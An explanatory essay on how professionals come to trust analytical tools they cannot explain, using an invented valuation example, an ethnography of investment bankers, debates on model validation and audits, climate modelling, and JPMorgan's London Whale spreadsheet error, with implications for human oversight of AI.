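# How professionals validate analytical tools they do not understand, and what this means for human oversight of AI

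## What does it mean to black-box an analytical tool?

To black-box an analytical tool is to take its output for granted without understanding how it works. Analytical tools, or analytical technologies, structure and process data to produce an analysis, and they range from spreadsheet models to AI systems. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) uses the terms "black-box" and "analytical technology" to describe investment bankers, some of whom relied on financial analyses without understanding the algorithms behind them. Black-boxing matters for AI because many plans for using AI safely depend on human oversight, which requires a person to notice, correct or stop a system's errors. That person may understand the AI system no better than those bankers understood the algorithms.

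### An invented valuation

In a simple invented example, an analyst has to value a private company that earned $50 million last year. The usual shortcut is to find similar companies with known prices and divide each one's price by its annual earnings to get a multiple. Five similar companies have multiples of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20. The analyst enters these into the firm's valuation tool, which averages them, multiplies the average by $50 million and reports a value of $500 million.

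The average used here is the mean, which is 10 because the five multiples add up to 50. The median, the middle multiple when the five are ranked, is 8 and would have given a value of $400 million. Nearly all of the gap comes from one peer, the company at 20. Without it, the mean falls to 7.5 and the value to $375 million.

Both the mean and the median can be justified. If the company resembles the fifth peer (both are growing fast, say), that peer's high multiple is relevant to the company's value, and the median mostly ignores it. If the fifth peer's multiple is high only because its earnings collapsed for a single year, the mean distorts the price by including it. So the tool isn't broken, but the analyst never learns that its builder chose one average over the other.

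The analyst checks the result and finds that the inputs match their sources and the arithmetic is right. The answer also looks plausible, because the individual peers imply prices from $300 million to $1 billion. With pencil and paper, the analyst would have had to choose between the mean and the median before getting an answer. In an earlier dissertation, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018), Anthony observed that knowledge workers' tools increasingly embed assumptions that the workers would once have made themselves. The choice of average is among the smallest such assumptions, yet in this case it changes the price by a quarter.

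### Verification, validation and legitimacy

Verification means checking that a calculation does what its designers specified. The valuation tool passes because its designers specified a mean and it computes a mean. Validation is harder, and means checking that the output is accurate enough for its intended use. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) gives a mathematical version for models of physical systems. The validator asks whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction. The intended use sets the tolerance, so a tool can only be called "validated" for a stated use. An investor sorting two hundred companies into small, medium and large could probably accept an error of $100 million, but a buyer about to sign a contract could not.

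People also use the word "validation" for much lighter checks. A formal validation study might compare several hundred of the tool's past valuations with the prices buyers later paid. The analyst who glances at the $500 million figure to see whether it looks sensible is validating it only in an everyday sense. Anthony uses "validating practices" to mean what people do in the course of work to confirm that an analysis is trustworthy, including glances and more careful checks.

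Some scientists think the terms "verification" and "validation" imply too much. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) discussed the models that governments use to judge, for example, whether buried nuclear waste will stay in place. They argued that verifying something means establishing its truth, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. An algorithm inside a program may be verifiable, but a groundwater model never is, because its inputs are incomplete and its assumptions may not hold at the next site. They took validation to be a weaker claim, "the establishment of legitimacy". On this reading, a model is valid if it has no known or detectable flaws, much as a contract is valid if nothing has nullified it. They objected that modellers and agencies go on to use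 the word in a much stronger sense. The US Department of Energy, for instance, had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

In that argument, a result has legitimacy when people accept it as proper to rely on, whether or not it is accurate. The $500 million figure has plenty of legitimacy because it came from the firm's own tool and passed the checks that colleagues expect.

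Even a good outcome may not show whether the tool is accurate. Suppose last year's earnings were unusually low, $62.5 million would be a fairer figure, and the median was the better average after all. Eight times $62.5 million is also $500 million. If the company sells for $500 million, confidence in the tool goes up and nobody finds out that two errors cancelled. Oreskes and colleagues warned that in their own field "a faulty model may appear to be correct" in this way, and modellers there often have no way of knowing that it has happened.

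### From settled instruments to a habit of users

The term "black box" predates worries about algorithms. In *Science in Action* (1987), Bruno Latour, one of the founders of the social study of science, traced it to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. When a piece of machinery or a set of commands was too complex, cyberneticians drew a little box in its place and considered only its inputs and outputs. Latour applied the idea to how scientists work.

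Latour opens with John Whittaker, a programmer who in 1985 switches on a computer at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and calls up a picture of the DNA double helix. Whittaker has no trouble with either the computer or the helix. Latour then goes back to 1951, when researchers in Cambridge could not say whether DNA had two strands or three, or whether the phosphate backbone ran inside or outside. In 1980, the engineers building the computer in Massachusetts could not get their prototype to run reliably for more than a few seconds. By 1985 the machine is "no more problematic than a piece of furniture", and the shape of the helix is an assumption buried in thousands of lines of Whittaker's code.

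Latour does not treat this as negligence. Whittaker is gambling on a huge program for comparing gene sequences, and he could hardly attempt it if he also had to re-establish the structure of DNA and redesign his computer. But the same chapter describes a case in which the accepted fact was wrong. While building their model, James Watson copied the chemical forms of the DNA bases from textbooks. His officemate Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer, told him the forms were wrong. Watson answered that several other textbooks showed the same ones. Donohue replied that organic chemists had favoured them for years on the flimsiest of grounds, and Watson, who knew Donohue's record on this kind of molecule, gave way. Agreement among textbooks gives a fact about as much legitimacy as it can have, yet these textbooks were wrong, and consulting more of them would have made Watson surer of the error. He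 needed someone who knew how the forms had got into the books, and he later admitted that without Donohue he might have kept working on a structure that could not be right.

A black box can open again when it breaks down. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter in the later book *Pandora's Hope*, illustrates this with an overhead projector that nobody notices during a lecture until it fails. Repairers then gather round, and what had seemed a single object turns out to be a lens, a bulb and other parts, each a small black box of its own. A projector's failure is easy to notice, whereas a valuation tool that uses an ill-suited average still produces its figure in the usual format, to the usual number of decimal places.

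*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes black-boxing as "a relational concept, not an objective property". The paper draws this conclusion from a laboratory study by Latour and Steve Woolgar, in which scientists trusted their mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances by the mass of their molecules, until a result was so strange that either the machine or the theory had to be wrong. Whether a tool is a black box depends on the person's relationship to it, so the same tool can be a black box to its user but not to its maker. The developer who typed the formula for a mean into the valuation tool, for example, knows what it does with a multiple of 20.

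On this view, opening the box is first a change of attitude, from taking the output for granted to treating it as something to investigate. An analyst who asks "which average?" has begun to open the tool before looking at any formulas. Experts can also black-box one part of a system while knowing another part intimately. Geiger and colleagues had in mind machine-learning researchers, who study their algorithms closely but routinely take for granted the "ground truth", the set of answers they treat as correct when they train or test a system.

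### Three sources of opacity

People often confuse black-boxing with opacity, a related idea. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its steps from input to output. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons for opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity.

Secrecy is the most familiar reason a tool is a black box. *Working and Organizing in the Age of the Learning Algorithm* (Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh, 2018) gives the examples of Google's search and Amazon's recommendations, which the companies guard as intellectual property. Some wildlife trackers give ecologists an animal's processed locations but withhold the raw data, according to the University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand*, an account of research led by Ivan Jarić of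 the University of Paris-Saclay. Some people defend secrecy because a credit score is harder to game when people don't know the formula. In the invented case, the vendor would lock the spreadsheet's cells.

Burrell calls a user's lack of training "technical illiteracy." Unlocking a spreadsheet's cells would not help an analyst who never learned the difference between a mean and a median. The barrier is much higher for large commercial systems. Faraj and colleagues noted that even a full audit of the code would inform only a small class of specialists.

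A tool can be too complex for even specialists to understand. A learning algorithm relies on numerical weights that change as more data comes in, rather than on instructions someone wrote in advance. Faraj and colleagues describe how Occupy Wall Street activists accused Twitter of keeping their movement off its list of trending topics. Twitter's engineers denied any censorship and could explain the code they had written, but not why the protests had failed to trend. If the valuation tool were a model trained on ten thousand past deals, it would have no cell labelled "average", and its maker might understand it little better than the analyst does.

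Disclosure addresses opacity caused by secrecy, and teaching addresses opacity caused by illiteracy, but neither helps much when the cause is complexity. Philosophers disagree over whether complexity needs a remedy at all in a system that has proved reliable.

Opacity and black-boxing can also occur separately. An analyst may have the formula one click away and the training to read it, but never look at it. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021), which draws on interviews with 17 practitioners, mostly at smaller organisations, includes an example of the opposite case. The head of analytics at a small real-estate company considered Amazon's ready-made models good products that involved "a lot of black box work", and was torn between using them and wanting software that the company could audit and debug. Those models were opaque to the company, but its head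 of analytics did not take them for granted. The distinction matters because publishing a tool's formula will not help a user who has no intention of reading it.

### Knowing that it works, how it works and when it fails

"Understanding a tool" covers at least three kinds of knowledge: that the tool usually works, how it works, and when it fails. It is easier than one might expect to have one without the others.

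Suppose the analyst's firm has used the valuation tool for years and its figures have mostly been close to the eventual prices. That record gives the analyst real knowledge of the tool's accuracy but almost none of its mechanism. If the five peers had stood at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the mean and the median would both have been 8. On peers like these, a tool built on the mean and one built on the median give the same answer, so even a long record of success cannot reveal which one the firm owns. Oreskes and colleagues called this nonuniqueness, meaning that more than one model can produce the same output. The difference appears, and starts to cost money, only when a peer like the one at 20 turns up.

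Knowing how the tool works would help, but not automatically. An analyst might know that it takes the mean and still not consider how one extreme value affects a mean. Someone who has never seen the formula might have noticed, over a few dozen deals, that the tool's estimates run high whenever one of the peers is very expensive. That person knows something about when the tool fails without knowing how it works, and is arguably the safer of the two to leave in charge of it. For anyone deciding whether to rely on today's figure, knowing when the tool fails is probably the most valuable of the three. A good track record provides this knowledge only if somebody has recorded the failures and looked at what they had in common.

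Black-boxing is not a problem in itself, since all skilled work relies on some tools that the people doing it have not examined. The analyst who worries about the average still trusts the spreadsheet's multiplication, the processor that runs it and the accountants who arrived at $50 million, and could not value a company otherwise. Geiger and colleagues also say explicitly that black-boxing is not inherently bad, and they draw attention to who gets to be sceptical and who has to suspend disbelief.

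Multiplication is probably safe to black-box. Ten times fifty is the same whatever the companies are like, and so many people use the function every day that a fault would soon be noticed. The choice of average has neither protection. The better choice depends on the peer companies, and a poor one produces a figure that looks like any other. An analyst who examines neither is almost certainly fine with the multiplication, but with this particular set of peers, the choice of average may put the result off by $100 million.

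## Why do professionals trust results they cannot explain?

The analyst in the valuation example is invented, but Anthony found real bankers in much the same position. She spent two years studying how four groups in one investment bank used their analytical technologies, and published the study in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 2021. The study was an inductive ethnography, so its evidence comes from people's ordinary work, and she developed her explanation from what she observed rather than setting out to test one.

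Bankers have particular difficulty knowing whether an analysis is right. An engineer who doubts a calculation about a beam can load the beam until it bends, but no law of nature fixes the value of a private company, and no instrument measures it. In her dissertation, Anthony described the bank's groups as validating their tools' outputs "when theoretical and physical mechanisms are absent". She set out to document the practices they relied on instead, and was surprised that bankers could carry them out without understanding the calculations their tools performed.

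### Two ways to divide the work

In the groups that took what Anthony calls the partitioned path, junior bankers used analytical tools to assemble the analysis, and only senior bankers interpreted it. In the co-construction groups, juniors assembled and interpreted the analysis. Seniors also interpreted it and gave juniors feedback on their reasoning and choices.

Both junior and senior bankers in the partitioned groups routinely treated the algorithms in their tools as black boxes. Bankers in the co-construction groups were aware of the algorithms and understood the effects they could have. That is a fairly modest standard, closer to knowing when a tool may mislead than to being able to rebuild it, and a banker could probably meet it without writing code.

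The invented valuation illustrates how the two paths could lead to such different results. In a partitioned group, the junior collects the five multiples, checks them against their sources, runs the tool and sends up a value of $500 million. The senior considers what $500 million means for the client. In a co-construction group, the junior also has to say what the figure means, and the senior might ask why a company priced at 20 times its earnings belongs with four others below 10. To answer, the junior will probably rerun the tool without that company. The value drops to $375 million, and the two are now discussing averages, though neither set out to study the algorithm.

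Anthony reports that black-boxing influenced the bankers' analyses. That influence isn't necessarily a fault, and with many sets of peers the two kinds of group would arrive at the same figure. She also found that black-boxing constrained the development of juniors' expertise, with consequences for their careers, which seems more serious. Juniors in partitioned groups missed the practice of interpreting, which they would need to do as seniors. They may never have developed the skill, whereas people often fear that AI will erode skills workers already have. If some of these juniors were later promoted within similar groups, they would be interpreting the output of tools they had never had to question, which would help explain why the seniors black-boxed too.

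### How two checks can leave a gap

It is easier to see why a junior might not ask how a tool works than why a senior would not, since the seniors presumably had the authority to ask. The division of labour may explain why they didn't, although this is an inference from Anthony's findings.

A junior who hands over the $500 million figure knows that someone more experienced will read it before any client does, and assumes that person would object if the method were unsuitable. The senior knows that the junior has spent hours using the tool, and assumes the junior would have noticed anything odd. Each has a sensible reason to trust the other. But the junior has checked only the inputs and the senior has checked only whether the answer is plausible, so neither has checked the choice between a mean and a median.

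This gets worse over time. When the senior raises no objection, the junior concludes that the method is fine, and when the junior keeps using it without complaint, the senior concludes the same. After a few dozen deals, both have what feels like a long record of agreement about a method neither has examined.

A team can reasonably divide up knowledge, as long as the pieces together cover the whole analysis. *Tools of the Trade*, an ethnography of traders at a major international investment bank, treats calculation as distributed across people and instruments. On that view, no single member of a team has to hold the whole calculation in their head, and it would be unreasonable to ask a senior banker to redo a junior's work. In the co-construction groups, knowledge overlapped because juniors and seniors both interpreted the analysis, whereas the partitioned groups apparently lacked one piece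 of the knowledge they needed.

### What one bank can show

The four groups belonged to the same bank, so differences in national regulation or the bank's overall culture can't easily explain why some groups black-boxed their tools and others did not. This makes the comparison more informative than one between two firms would have been. The study also shows that busy professionals don't always black-box complicated software, since some of the bankers avoided doing so.

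The study cannot show how common either path is, because it covers only four groups in one bank, and those groups were not chosen to represent knowledge workers in general.

The cause is also uncertain. Anthony argues that the way a group divided its validating practices shaped what its members understood. But their understanding may have shaped the division, since seniors who already understood the algorithms may have found it natural to discuss them with juniors. Workload may also have affected both. Junior bankers often work 100-hour weeks, and a group under heavier pressure might split its tasks more sharply and have less time to wonder about averages. The particular people involved could matter as well. In the third essay of her dissertation, Anthony followed technology use in a knowledge-work group over time and found that departures led the group to change how it used its tools.

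An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning teams either to divide interpretation among their members or to do it together. If the teams that interpreted together understood their tools no better, the division of labour would be a symptom of poor understanding, not its cause. Without such an experiment, it would help to find a group that switched from one arrangement to the other and see whether its members' understanding changed afterwards.

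Some professionals push back against tools they can't follow, and an explanation of trust has to account for them too. *Accommodating machine learning algorithms*, a paper on professional service firms, cites Anthony among several studies of how professionals respond to machine learning. Those studies suggest that the response may depend on whether the people promoting the technology can find acceptable ways to change professional work and deal with negative reactions from those whose work "inscrutable algorithms" have changed.

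### Who can afford to ask

Questioning a tool may be socially risky. Anthony developed a version of this idea in 2018, in her dissertation and in an article on "epistemic technologies" called *To Question or Accept?*. Scarbrough and colleagues (2024), in *The AI of the Beholder*, quote her definition of an epistemic technology as "a tool that plays a key part in the ongoing construction of knowledge", and apply it to AI in the professions. Anthony proposes a theoretical model in which differences in status shape how people interpret and use a new technology, including whether they try to understand its assumptions.

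A junior who asks "which average does this use?" may seem not to know something they should. A senior could find asking even more embarrassing, because colleagues see them as the expert. Scarbrough and colleagues argue that technologies such as AI challenge professionals' claims to unique expertise. Professionals who feel threatened by this may be reluctant to weaken their claims further by admitting ignorance.

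Status can also help a challenge get taken seriously. Watson accepted Donohue's objection to the textbook forms of the DNA bases partly because he knew Donohue's record. He might have ignored the same objection from a student.

The bank study counts against the simplest version of the status explanation, in which a gap in rank is enough by itself to cause black-boxing. Seniors outranked juniors on both paths, but only the partitioned groups routinely black-boxed their tools. The seniors in those groups did so even though they outranked the people who ran the software, which is also hard to explain by rank.

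How seniors use their status may matter more. When a senior questions a junior's reasoning on every deal, questions become ordinary, and the junior will find it easier to ask one. This version of the explanation is harder to refute, but a researcher could still do it by comparing juniors who sit across from a managing director with colleagues of equal rank who can query a tool anonymously. If both groups black-boxed the tool equally often, fear of losing face would not explain why people don't ask questions.

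### Procedures that everyone accepts

Status concerns relations inside a team, but in *Institutionalized Organizations* the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) studied what the rest of society expects an organisation to do. They began by observing that organisations adopt many formal procedures that have little to do with working efficiently.

Meyer and Rowan argued that society holds certain rules about how a proper organisation operates. They called these rules "myths" because people take them for granted as the right way to do things, whether or not anyone has shown that they work. In their account, an organisation that adopts the rules gains legitimacy, which brings resources, stability and a better chance of survival. But the rules may fit the daily work badly, so the organisation lets its formal structure and its actual activities diverge, which they called decoupling. It also cuts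 back on internal control, relying on "a logic of confidence and good faith" rather than on inspection and evaluation.

An organisation can protect its legitimacy by inspecting less. Meyer and Rowan reasoned that everyone in such an organisation is supposed to assume that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith, and that an inspection calls this assumption into question. An inspection may also reveal a problem. A bank that presents its valuations as the product of a rigorous standard method has little to gain from discovering that the method depends on one peer company.

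This fits the partitioned teams rather well. A junior and a senior who each assume that the other understands the tool are relying on confidence and good faith, and neither has to be lazy or dishonest. It also fits the modest sense of "valid" that Oreskes and colleagues defended, since a model may have no known flaws only because nobody has looked for them.

Legitimacy could explain only part of what the bank study found. It could explain why the bank tolerated partitioned groups, since their analyses evidently satisfied whoever received them. But all four groups belonged to the same bank, so they presumably faced much the same outside expectations about what a proper valuation looks like. Legitimacy can't readily explain why some groups did more than those expectations required.

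The theory makes claims that could turn out false. An episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, *Institutionalized Rules and Formal Structures*, lists the lines of research that the article opened up, including whether organisations that adopt more of the accepted rules are more legitimate, more successful and better able to survive. If banks that abandoned the standard valuation methods kept their clients and did just as well, that would count against the theory.

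This test is hard to interpret because accepted procedures are often good procedures, so a firm may do badly without them for ordinary technical reasons. The test is more informative when evidence emerges that a standard method is inaccurate but clients still expect firms to use it. Firms that valued the method for its accuracy should then drop it quickly, while firms that valued it for its legitimacy should keep it until clients change their minds. Researchers could also run a smaller test by giving bankers the same figure and attributing it either to the firm's standard tool or to a spreadsheet that a colleague built last week. If the bankers checked the figure equally hard in both cases, the tool's accepted standing would not be what reassured them.

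### The comfort of an audit

An organisation that wanted to look inside its tools might commission an audit. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997), subtitled *Rituals of Verification*, gives reason for caution about what an audit would provide. Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described an explosion of auditing in the United Kingdom and North America since the early 1980s. Besides financial audits, there were now medical, environmental, teaching and technology audits, among others. He traced the growth to political demands for accountability. LSE's summary of his research contrasts this expanded role with the older idea of an audit as a neutral way to gather, evaluate and present evidence.

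Power uses "verification" in a wider sense than the technical one, to cover all checking up on people and organisations. The important point for analytical tools is that the growth of auditing rests more on checking systems of control than on checking the activity itself, according to a reading note on Power from the Cnam seminar *Philosophie et Management* in Paris.

An auditor checking the valuation tool this way might ask whether the firm has a policy on valuation software, whether someone approved the current version and whether a second person signed off each analysis. The answers could all be yes even if the tool takes the mean of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20. The auditor would then issue a clean report, and people who rely on the tool would feel more confident in it.

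On this account, an audit is a ritual because performing it produces comfort, whatever it finds. Most people who take comfort from an audit have no idea how the auditor conducted it, so they trust the tool because of a check they don't understand either. In a partitioned group, a senior's sign-off may similarly reassure everyone who reads the analysis afterwards. The comparison is suggestive at best, since Anthony's study concerned validation by the bankers themselves and not formal auditing.

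Power's thesis has had critics, including Josephine Maltby of the York Management School, who called a working paper *There is no such thing as audit society*. She began by acknowledging that Power's terms had been extraordinarily successful for language from an academic paper, let alone one about audit, and had spread well beyond accounting into the social sciences and serious journalism. But they could have caught on because a description of empty checking matches how people feel about filling in forms, while the checks still do some good. People who expect an auditor may keep better records or test a spreadsheet more carefully, even if the auditor never opens it.

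A researcher could test whether the comfort people take from an audit depends on its ability to find errors by planting mistakes in a set of tools and commissioning two kinds of audit, one that reruns the calculations and one that only reviews the paperwork. If users' confidence rose equally after both, that would support Power's ritual explanation. If it rose only where the audit could have caught the mistakes, that would count against the explanation, because people would be responding to evidence. It would also count against the explanation if confidence reliably fell when an audit found errors.

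### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that it is an oversimplification to expect the people who make a technology to trust it most and people who know nothing about it to fear it. In his view, several pieces of research pointed to a more complicated pattern.

He drew the pattern as a curve, plotting how uncertain people are about a piece of knowledge against how far they are from where it is produced. Makers, at the near end, are fairly uncertain. Outsiders who distrust the institution behind the technology, or who favour a rival, are more uncertain. Uncertainty is lowest in the trough between these groups, among people who are committed to the technology and use its results but did not make it.

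Users may trust a tool more than its makers do, probably because the makers see what went into it. For *Adjusting to Policy Expectations in Climate Change Modeling*, Shackley, Risbey and colleagues surveyed 19 climate modellers about flux adjustments, which were corrections to the exchange of heat and water between a model's ocean and its atmosphere. These corrections kept the simulated climate from drifting away from the real one. Someone who sees such a model reproduce today's climate may credit its physics for the match, but the modeller who added the correction knows that it helped.

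Bankers using a valuation tool that someone else built belong in the trough. But the co-construction groups were users too, and Anthony found that they understood how their algorithms could affect a result. Users seem able to move closer to a technology without becoming its makers. This understanding did not necessarily make those bankers trust their tools less, since a person can understand an algorithm's effects and still conclude that the tool is suitable.

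Users' confidence also depends on what the people nearer to the tool choose to show them. In 2026, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* described research led by Virginia Leavell on two urban planning organisations that used the same AI simulation tool. Leavell uses "artificial certainty" to mean the illusion that a complex future will play out in a knowable way. The planners could influence how certain the future looked to lay people, for example by changing the level of detail in the tool's realistic pictures. Two audiences at the same distance from a tool may therefore differ greatly in confidence, which a curve that plots confidence against distance alone cannot show.

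### When the makers believe too much

Myanna Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) challenges MacKenzie's trough most directly. The trough implies that the producers of a technology are the best judges of its accuracy. Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who dealt with them. The modellers worked on general circulation models, large computer simulations used to project how human emissions may change the climate. Lahsen found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings.

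Lahsen also questioned whether "producer" and "user" are separate positions. People at several sites contribute to a general circulation model, so a scientist who writes the cloud code might be a producer of that part but only a user of the ocean code a colleague wrote.

Some of Lahsen's evidence comes from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, where meteorologists wanted a chance to validate the models. In passages that the blog Climate Audit reproduced in *Truth Machines* (2006), they complained to her of a "fortress mentality" among modellers. One said that model developers had "built themselves into a shell into which external ideas do not enter". Lahsen also recorded a joke among modellers about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite whenever its data did not match their model. They said the next best thing would be to insert the model's output into the satellite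 data.

This evidence needs some care because Climate Audit is a sceptic's blog that picked the passages to embarrass climate modellers. The modellers had also kept their distance from the meteorologists, who therefore had a grievance as well as an outside view. People who joke about preferring a model to a satellite may be too attached to the model, or they may be well aware of that temptation. Lahsen suggested that the jokes may reflect some recognition of the tendency.

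Isaac Held, a climate modeller, responded to the blog Climate Audit in its comments. He wrote that modellers varied, with some overselling their work and others being too critical of it, and that most spent the bulk of their time comparing models with observations and studying the differences. He gave examples of known faults. In one, simulated El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, occurred too often. In another, summer rain in the American Midwest peaked in the afternoon in the model but at night in reality.

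Held also defended a case in which scientists seemed to trust models blindly. A US government report had found that, over the long term, models showed the air high above the tropics warming faster than the surface, while measurements did not. The report favoured errors in the measurements as the explanation, which the blog's author took as modellers blaming the data. Held replied that models, simple theory and observations all agreed about the same pattern during El Niño, and that nobody had tuned the models to produce it. The disputed measurements therefore conflicted with theory and the El Niño observations as well as with the models. He called the disagreement "a real tension", and thought that models flexible enough to fit any observation would be useless.

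Held was one of the insiders whose judgement Lahsen had questioned, so his reply can't settle the matter, but it does show why it is hard to prove that someone trusts a model too much. Someone who sides with a model against a measurement may be infatuated with the model, or may reasonably judge that the model is better supported. An observer has to know the other evidence to tell which.

O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, gives the modellers more credit than Lahsen does. From numerous published examples, he identified general strategies that climate scientists use to find out why a model has gone wrong, including reasoning from the physics. He concluded that they have a "tacit-yet-working understanding" of their models, and that some philosophers have underrated it. The examples are good evidence that modellers can track down many errors, but weaker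 evidence against Lahsen, because published diagnoses include only errors that somebody noticed.

Like the bankers, the modellers Lahsen studied could not yet check whether their long-range projections were right. "We were essentially predicting worlds we couldn't see for a very long time," the climate scientist Tiffany Shaw said in Quanta Magazine's *A 3D Model of Earth* (2025). By then, actual changes in the climate had validated the models and exposed shortcomings that modellers were working to fix. The complaint that modellers sometimes missed their models' limitations can therefore be true even though the models got a good deal right.

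Lahsen called for a picture of uncertainty with more dimensions than distance, and her case does seem to rule out the trough as a general law, though it could still be a tendency. To test this fairly, researchers would have to decide who counts as a maker, a user or an outsider before asking how confident each person is. Otherwise they could too easily find a confident modeller and say that this person must really have been a user. If makers classified this way turned out to be at least as confident as users across several technologies, there would be no trough to explain.

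### Trust that people learn

A much plainer explanation is that people trust their tools because the tools have worked well for them. *The Confidence Equation*, published in the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes six studies in which people rated companies' credit with suggestions from an AI system. Over three sessions, people's own initial estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions, and their overall accuracy improved. They appear to have learned something from the system, which is enough to explain why they would come to rely on it, without appealing to ritual or status.

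This probably accounts for much of the everyday trust in software, but it works best where people can find out whether they were right. The credit researchers had a standard for measuring accuracy, but a banker with a valuation often has none and may learn only that colleagues and clients accept the tool's figures.

Experts do not always defer to a system's advice, according to studies cited in *Believing or doubting*, a review by the French data-protection authority CNIL. The review also describes a study whose participants generally followed advice whether it came from a person or a machine. CNIL suggests that the advice may have influenced participants simply because they had no chance to make up their own minds before seeing it. In other research that CNIL reviewed, people gave less weight to advice that contradicted their existing opinion, but they still gave it some.

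If that is right, the order in which people do things may matter as much as their attitude to the technology. In a partitioned group, the junior runs the tool but isn't expected to interpret the result, and the senior begins with a finished analysis. Neither may ever form an independent view of what the company is worth. A senior who roughly estimated the value before opening the junior's file might be surprised by $500 million and ask where it came from.

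## Which errors pass the accepted checks?

In banking, brain imaging and forensic DNA analysis, trained people ran the checks their colleagues accepted and missed a serious error. At JPMorgan Chase, a Model Review Group examined models before anyone used them, which was a much more formal check than a senior banker's look at a finished valuation. The group approved a risk model in January 2012, and the bank relied on it but had abandoned it by May.

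### A bank's measure of its own risk

The model estimated 95% value at risk, the loss that JPMorgan's portfolio should have exceeded on about one trading day in twenty. The portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. It held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. The bank lost about $6 billion on them.

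To estimate how much a portfolio might lose tomorrow, a model needs a figure for how much the underlying rates usually move in a day. The modeller meant to divide each move by the average of the old and new rates. If a rate goes from 100 to 110, the move is 10 and the average is 105, which gives 9.5%. But the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates, according to the bank's 2013 task force report, quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013). In this example the sum is 210, which gives 4.8%.

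The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the mistake halved every move it affected. The error was hard to spot by eye because calm days still looked calmer than violent ones, and a chart of the results would have had the right shape with the wrong numbers on its axis. The task force thought the error had probably halved the estimated volatility and lowered the value at risk. It could not say how much the error had lowered the value at risk, partly because it did not know whether every instrument in the portfolio was affected.

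The Model Review Group approved the model on 30 January 2012. The reviewers knew that it ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. They accepted a plan to automate the process, but the unit never carried it out. The task force also found that the group had asked for only limited back-testing (comparing a model's past estimates with what then happened) and had not compared the new model's figures with the old model's. The reviewers thought such a comparison would add nothing because the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate.

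The unit had reason to want a quick answer because it had exceeded its value-at-risk limit that month and pushed the whole bank over its limit too, according to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit while the unit waited for the new model. On 23 January, the trader who supervised the modeller told him by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", according to the task force passages in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The task force saw some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result and became more willing to overlook operational flaws.

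The unit's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million when the new model came in, even though nobody had sold anything. That drop should have attracted attention, but it attracted little because the people involved had expected the new model to produce a lower number. The result looked plausible to them, much as $500 million did to the analyst in the valuation example.

The review could not reliably have caught the division error, because it concentrated on the model's method and the error was in the spreadsheet that implemented it. A reviewer could read a correct description of the formula and agree with it without ever opening the cell. The task force also could not establish when the error had entered the calculation. When people edit spreadsheets by hand, a modeller might break a correct formula after a reviewer has approved it.

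Back-testing could have caught the error fairly quickly. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses exceed a correct 95% figure on 5% of days, but they exceed a figure half that size on about 20% of days. Over sixty trading days, that means about twelve such losses instead of three. The real distribution was certainly messier than a bell curve, and nobody knows whether the error exactly halved the final figure, but a simple test can detect a gap of this size.

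The losses came before the bank found the error. On 13 April, a regulatory filing put the unit's average value at risk for the quarter at $67 million. On 10 May, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, disclosed without explanation that the bank had changed the formulas near the start of the year. The bank went back to the old model, which put the average at $129 million and the quarter-end figure at $186 million, as Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) reported. The bank found the faulty division only after deciding to revert. It also found that one pricing step had been running on an analytics package that the reviewers had not approved.

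The spreadsheet error was only part of the reason JPMorgan lost $6 billion. Traders chose the positions, and managers let them keep trading. The faulty model gave people who wanted to keep the positions an official number that allowed them to. Some of the fall in estimated risk from $129 million to $67 million may have been intended, since the new model was supposed to differ from the old one. Senate investigators found that the unit also had other warnings. Early in 2012, a separate risk measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the actual loss, but a risk manager in the unit dismissed the number as "garbage".

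The error probably survived partly because it made the risk look too low, which gave nobody a reason to complain. James Kwak, the law professor who wrote the Baseline Scenario piece, pointed out that a bank will act if a spreadsheet mistake makes its risk look too high (as noted in Business Insider). Traders who are told to cut their positions will check the formulas until they find the mistake.

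### Brain activity in people who were doing nothing

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often 100,000 or more. To find which regions respond to faces, for example, a researcher compares each voxel's signal when people see faces with its signal when they don't.

With so many comparisons, some will look significant by luck. If each voxel has a one in a thousand chance of passing the threshold when there is no real effect, about 100 out of 100,000 will pass anyway. Researchers often deal with this by discarding any cluster of adjacent passing voxels that is below a minimum size. The software sets that minimum so that pure noise should produce at least one surviving cluster, anywhere in the brain, in only 5% of analyses.

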